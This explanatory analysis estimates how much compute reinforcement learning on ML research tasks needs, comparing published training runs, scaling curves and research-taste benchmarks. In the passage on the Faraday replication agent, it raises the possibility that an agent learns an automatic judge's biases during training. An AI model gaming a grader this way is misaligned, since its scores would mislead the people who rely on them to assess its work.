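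Measured results are better evidence than any bound of how much models learn, but few exist. Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI replied that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

Ord explains the success of reinforcement learning by arguing that it teaches narrow skills well but adds little breadth. It mainly improves the skills a lab trains on, whereas pre-training covered thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen. An agent could therefore become much better at Kaggle tasks without becoming better at research on large models.

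## What training runs of known size achieved

Published training runs on ML tasks have used between about 600 and 26,000 scored attempts. At ten GPU-hours per episode, $10 million buys 333,000 full episodes, more than ten times as many attempts as the largest of these runs used. Some of the published runs raised a model's average score without raising its best result, while others improved its performance on tasks it hadn't been trained on.

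### Learning to propose research ideas

Si and colleagues did the largest of these runs by known GPU-hours. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B to write research ideas in plain language, and a second language model turned each idea into a change to an existing program's code. The second model wrote ten versions of the change, could try up to twice to correct any version that didn't fit the program, and submitted the first one that did. The software ran that version as an experiment and used the result as the reward for the idea.

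There were two tasks, each with its own training run. In the pre-training task, an idea had to lower the loss of a small language model after 25 minutes of training on eight GPUs. In the post-training task, it had to improve a training method so that another small model solved more mathematics problems after a fixed time on one GPU. The pre-training run had batches of 128 ideas and lasted 68 epochs:

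128 × 68 = 8,704 episodes

8,704 × 8 GPUs × 25 minutes ≈ 29,000 GPU-hours

The paper reports 128 ideas per epoch, so an epoch is one batch. The 29,000 GPU-hours are an upper limit because a program that crashes doesn't use its full 25 minutes. At $3 per GPU-hour they cost $87,000, which an academic group with $100,000 could afford. But running a whole batch at once took 1,024 GPUs. With 16 GPUs, the full training run would have taken up to 76 days.

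The GPUs were probably faster than H100s, because the original code reached a loss of 3.255 within the 25 minutes but took 35.9 minutes to reach 3.28 on eight H100s. The run would therefore have needed at least 1.4 times as many GPU-hours on H100s.

The post-training run had 40 batches of 256 ideas, or 10,240 episodes. Each hour of run time allowed per idea added at most 10,240 GPU-hours to the total.

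| | Pre-training task | Post-training task |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward at the start | 0.194 | 0.253 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.246 | 0.343 |
| Reward for the unchanged code | 0.307 | 0.480 |
| Best reward in each batch | No clear rise | No clear rise |

Even after training, the average idea earned less reward than leaving the code alone, largely because ideas that failed to run earned zero. If every idea that ran had been as good as the original code, the average rewards on the pre-training task would mean that 63% of ideas ran at the start and 80% at the end. Fewer crashes could therefore explain the whole improvement. Si and colleagues also convert the averages into losses of 5.150 and 4.066 by dividing 1 by the average reward, but a typical experiment's loss was lower.

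The ideas also became more alike. Two simple changes, replacing one normalization method with another and averaging the model's weights over time, accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch at the start and 119 by the end. The model's reasoning before each idea became shorter too. Ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated, so training favoured short reasoning and simple ideas.

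The coding model may have caused some of those failures. In a separate test on the post-training task, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran when Sonnet also wrote the code, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 wrote it. A reward of zero can therefore mean that the idea was bad or that the coding model couldn't implement it.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies: showing the model earlier ideas and their results, rewarding longer output, and penalizing ideas that resembled those of the previous batch. They stopped these runs early because they saw no clear gain, so longer runs might have worked. The underlying difficulty is that GRPO increases the average reward, whereas a researcher may prefer one excellent idea among a hundred failures.

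### Search with a tenth of the compute

The same paper tests evolutionary search, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model generates a batch of ideas, receives the results, and then either combines the successful ideas or generates different ones. The share of combinations grows over ten rounds.

On the pre-training task, each search used 800 ideas and at most 2,700 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the reinforcement learning run. The best idea, from Claude Opus 4.5, cut the time to reach a loss of 3.28 from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. The fastest human entry in the public contest took 2.1 minutes. On the post-training task, the best of 500 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course. All 500 were scored on the same validation problems, so luck probably contributed to the top result.

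The comparison between the two methods favors search, which used much stronger models than Qwen3-30B. Search also gives the model more information, because the model reads which ideas worked and by how much. In the main training runs, the model learned about earlier results only through changes to its weights. When both methods used GPT-5 and had the same number of attempts, search also beat generating ideas independently.

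A lab that wants a better solution to one problem should therefore try search first. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation by one of the study's two lead authors, also presents the project as search. But search does not change the model, and two of the three models soon stopped finding better ideas. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding them with more rounds.

### Other runs and their gains

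The table sets these runs beside others on ML tasks, coding and mathematics.

| Run | Training tasks | Scored attempts | GPU-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, pre-training | 1 | 8,704 | Up to 29,000 | Average reward up 27%, best unchanged |
| Si and colleagues, post-training | 1 | 10,240 | Up to 10,240 per hour allowed | Average accuracy from 25% to 34%, best unchanged |
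| Yang and colleagues | 1 in each of 12 runs | – | 192–576 per run | Best results 22% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the same tasks |
| Tian and Yang, speedrun | 1 | 640 | Up to 2,100 | Lower loss than ordinary training on the same task |
| ML-Agent | 9 | Single steps from 10,000 states | Up to 5,000 to collect the states | Scripts improved by 15.9% on ten new tasks |
| SandMLE, largest model | 848 | 6,400 | About 500 for experiments | From 3 to 6 medals on 22 real Kaggle tasks |
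| AceGRPO | 134 | 25,600 single steps | 4,600, mostly on gaming cards | Medal rate from 27% to 52% on 22 Kaggle tasks |
| DeepSWE, coding | About 4,500 | 102,400 | 9,216 | From about 23% to 42% on SWE-bench Verified |
| R1-Zero, mostly mathematics | About 200,000 | 5.3 million | 101,000 | From 16% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition |

These results use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they roughly indicate how many episodes a clear gain takes. DeepSWE nearly doubled its score with less than a third of the 333,000 ML research episodes that $10 million would buy. AceGRPO's model nearly doubled its medal rate with a thirteenth as many attempts, although each attempt was one program instead of a full episode. R1-Zero used 16 times as many episodes as $10 million would buy. On this evidence, 333,000 episodes are probably enough for a clear gain on a family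 of research tasks if the model already succeeds at some of them.

### How gains grow with compute

None of the runs on ML tasks is long enough to show what ten times more compute would add. The best evidence comes from mathematics. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

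$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R<sub>0</sub>* is the share solved at the start and *R<sub>C</sub>* the share solved after *C* GPU-hours. *A* is the ceiling the run approaches, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain, and *B* determines how steep the curve is.

Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The table uses their fitted values for this run, which had a batch size of 2,048, and for their standard recipe, which had a batch size of 768.

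| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain, batches of 768 | Share of the possible gain, batches of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 58% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 46% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | Over 99% | 98% |
| Ceiling | 61.0% of problems solved | 64.5% of problems solved |

With small batches, the run gains almost nothing from the last 90,000 GPU-hours. Large batches are slower but reach a higher ceiling, although the 3.5-point difference isn't far above the 2-point margin Khatri and colleagues allow for chance. A comparison at 3,000 GPU-hours would have favoured the small batches.

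Other choices changed the ceiling more. In an early version of the method, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model had a ceiling of 71%, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the training compute. A lab can first use cheap mathematics tasks to find choices that lower the ceiling, so that it doesn't spend millions of dollars on research episodes with a method whose results stop improving early.

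The standard recipe needed about 1,500 GPU-hours per 1,000 steps, so it reached the midpoint of its curve after roughly 1,700 steps, or 1.3 million answers. The same number of research episodes, at ten GPU-hours each, would cost $39 million. However, DeepSWE and AceGRPO made large gains with far fewer attempts, so the mathematics curve is a poor guide to how many episodes another kind of task needs, though its flattening is more likely to carry over to other tasks.

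A research run can't easily produce its own curve. Khatri and colleagues tested the model every 100 steps and got about 75 points over their longest run, but a run with day-long episodes may end after 100 steps. To get enough points, the lab would have to test every few steps, and each test would require more research episodes.

### The 10,000-fold estimate

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* gives a much less favourable estimate, based on charts OpenAI published for its models o1 and o3. In the o1 charts, 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised the score on AIME from about 33% to 66%. An increase from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. The o3 chart is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. By comparison, 100 times more compute for answering questions raised the score from 20% to 80%.

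The budgets of $100,000, $10 million and $1 billion considered earlier also span a factor of 10,000. If research tasks followed Ord's line, each 100-fold increase in budget would add about 33 points to a benchmark score in the middle of its range.

Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and that the charts have few data points. It added that Khatri and colleagues' method has more than twice the slope of ordinary GRPO on comparable tests, though at much lower compute. If the slope of Ord's line doubled, the same gain would take 100 times more compute instead of 10,000 times more. OpenAI had little reason to save compute when reinforcement learning was a small part of its training cost.

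The percentages in the two sets of curves measure different things. Ord's are scores on a fixed competition, while those of Khatri and colleagues are shares of the total gain one run can achieve on problems like those it trains on. With their standard recipe, going from 20% to 80% of that gain takes only about four times more compute, but a run can achieve nearly all of it and still score far below 80%.

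Ord's line may also be too pessimistic for ML research. In mathematics, answers tend to get longer during training, so some of the extra compute goes into longer episodes. If episode length grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many episodes. Research episodes have a time limit, and once they reach it, almost all extra compute goes into running more episodes.

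Using more compute after training instead is also more expensive in research, because an agent given 100 times more compute for a problem will probably run many more experiments. If a normal attempt takes ten GPU-hours, the larger one takes 1,000 and costs $3,000. A $10 million training run that achieved the same improvement would pay for itself after about 3,400 problems.

### From one task to a family of tasks

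Si, Yang, Tian and their colleagues tested each model on the task it had trained on, so their runs don't show whether it learned anything general. Si and colleagues used a single prompt for each task and compare this with earlier training on a single mathematics problem. Their average reward rose much as it did in that earlier work, but a model that answers every research problem with the same two changes hasn't become better at research.

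Nine training tasks may be enough for some transfer, since ML-Agent trained on that many and improved on new tasks, though mostly on two of them. No run varied the number of tasks while keeping the number of episodes constant, so it's unclear how many tasks a lab needs.

The broadest transfer so far comes from replication tasks. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), from the company Inherent, describes 310 tasks based on 100 papers, in which an agent has to replicate figures without seeing the original plots, within limits on time and compute. Inherent trained Faraday, an agent with 27 billion parameters, on ML papers and then tested it on papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as weather forecasting and materials science. Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on both the ML papers and the science papers.

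In the accompanying paper of the same title, Hughes (2026) reports that the automatic judge has little noise and agrees with human assessments. A judge that agrees with people on average can still have biases that an agent learns during training. If the same judge scored the new papers, some of Faraday's lead could come from learning those biases. Faraday also delegates programming to other coding agents, so its result is evidence more of skill at directing a replication than of skill at writing the code.

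### Whether cheaper tasks produce better researchers

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model decides which research experiments are worth running. Its eight unpublished tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The tested model describes each experiment and interprets the result, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100.

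Models are compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. If the expert needed 20 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Their final scores, regardless of the compute used, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, so the recent acceleration is in how efficiently models use compute to reach good results.

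Jaffe and Sherburn think labs may not yet be training directly for this skill, and it may have improved as a by-product of general progress. If they are right, training on cheaper tasks, together with better pre-training, has already produced models that choose experiments more efficiently than experts. That would be a strong argument against paying for hundreds of thousands of research episodes. But leading labs don't publish how much they train on research tasks, so expensive episodes could account for some of the improvement.

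The tasks favour transfer from mathematics and coding because scoring is quick and has little noise. In a variant of four tasks, the models had no access to the scoring function and had to devise their own measure of progress, as researchers often do. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, both drops could be due to chance, but one would expect them if the models had learned mostly from tasks with clear scores.

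The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest human participants measured the variation between repeated runs in their first experiment and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. Tasks with exact scores give an agent little reason to learn to repeat experiments. It could learn to do so from ML experiments with noisy results, if the grader reruns the code with new seeds.

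None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component. Most used existing methods, combined them or, less often, modified them. The experts invented nothing either, so the tasks may not call for invention. We can't use them to determine whether cheaper training produces original research.

Predicting the result of an experiment is another part of this skill. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results of the same run. By their trend line, models are halfway between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

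Models' skill on measurable tasks doesn't seem to carry over fully to judging research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Experts can be wrong about which project will succeed, but an experiment to find out would cost far more. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also concludes that AI can't yet do so, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

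Training directly on tasks like those in TasteVal would be possible but slow. At $3 per GPU-hour, the experiments in one attempt cost $120, so $10 million would buy 83,000 attempts, not counting inference. Each attempt can last up to 120 hours, so 100 synchronous steps could take 500 days. A lab therefore has a strong reason to find out how much a model can learn from cheaper tasks.

A lab could train two copies of the same model with equal compute, one on short ML tasks and the other on mathematics and coding, then test both on long research tasks. With six attempts on each of eight tasks, testing one copy would take 1,920 GPU-hours, or about $5,800. A modest difference between the copies would be hard to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its compute efficiency rose by 38%, but with six attempts on each of six tasks, the interval ran from a 14%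 loss to a 118% gain. The lab would need more tasks to detect an improvement of that size.
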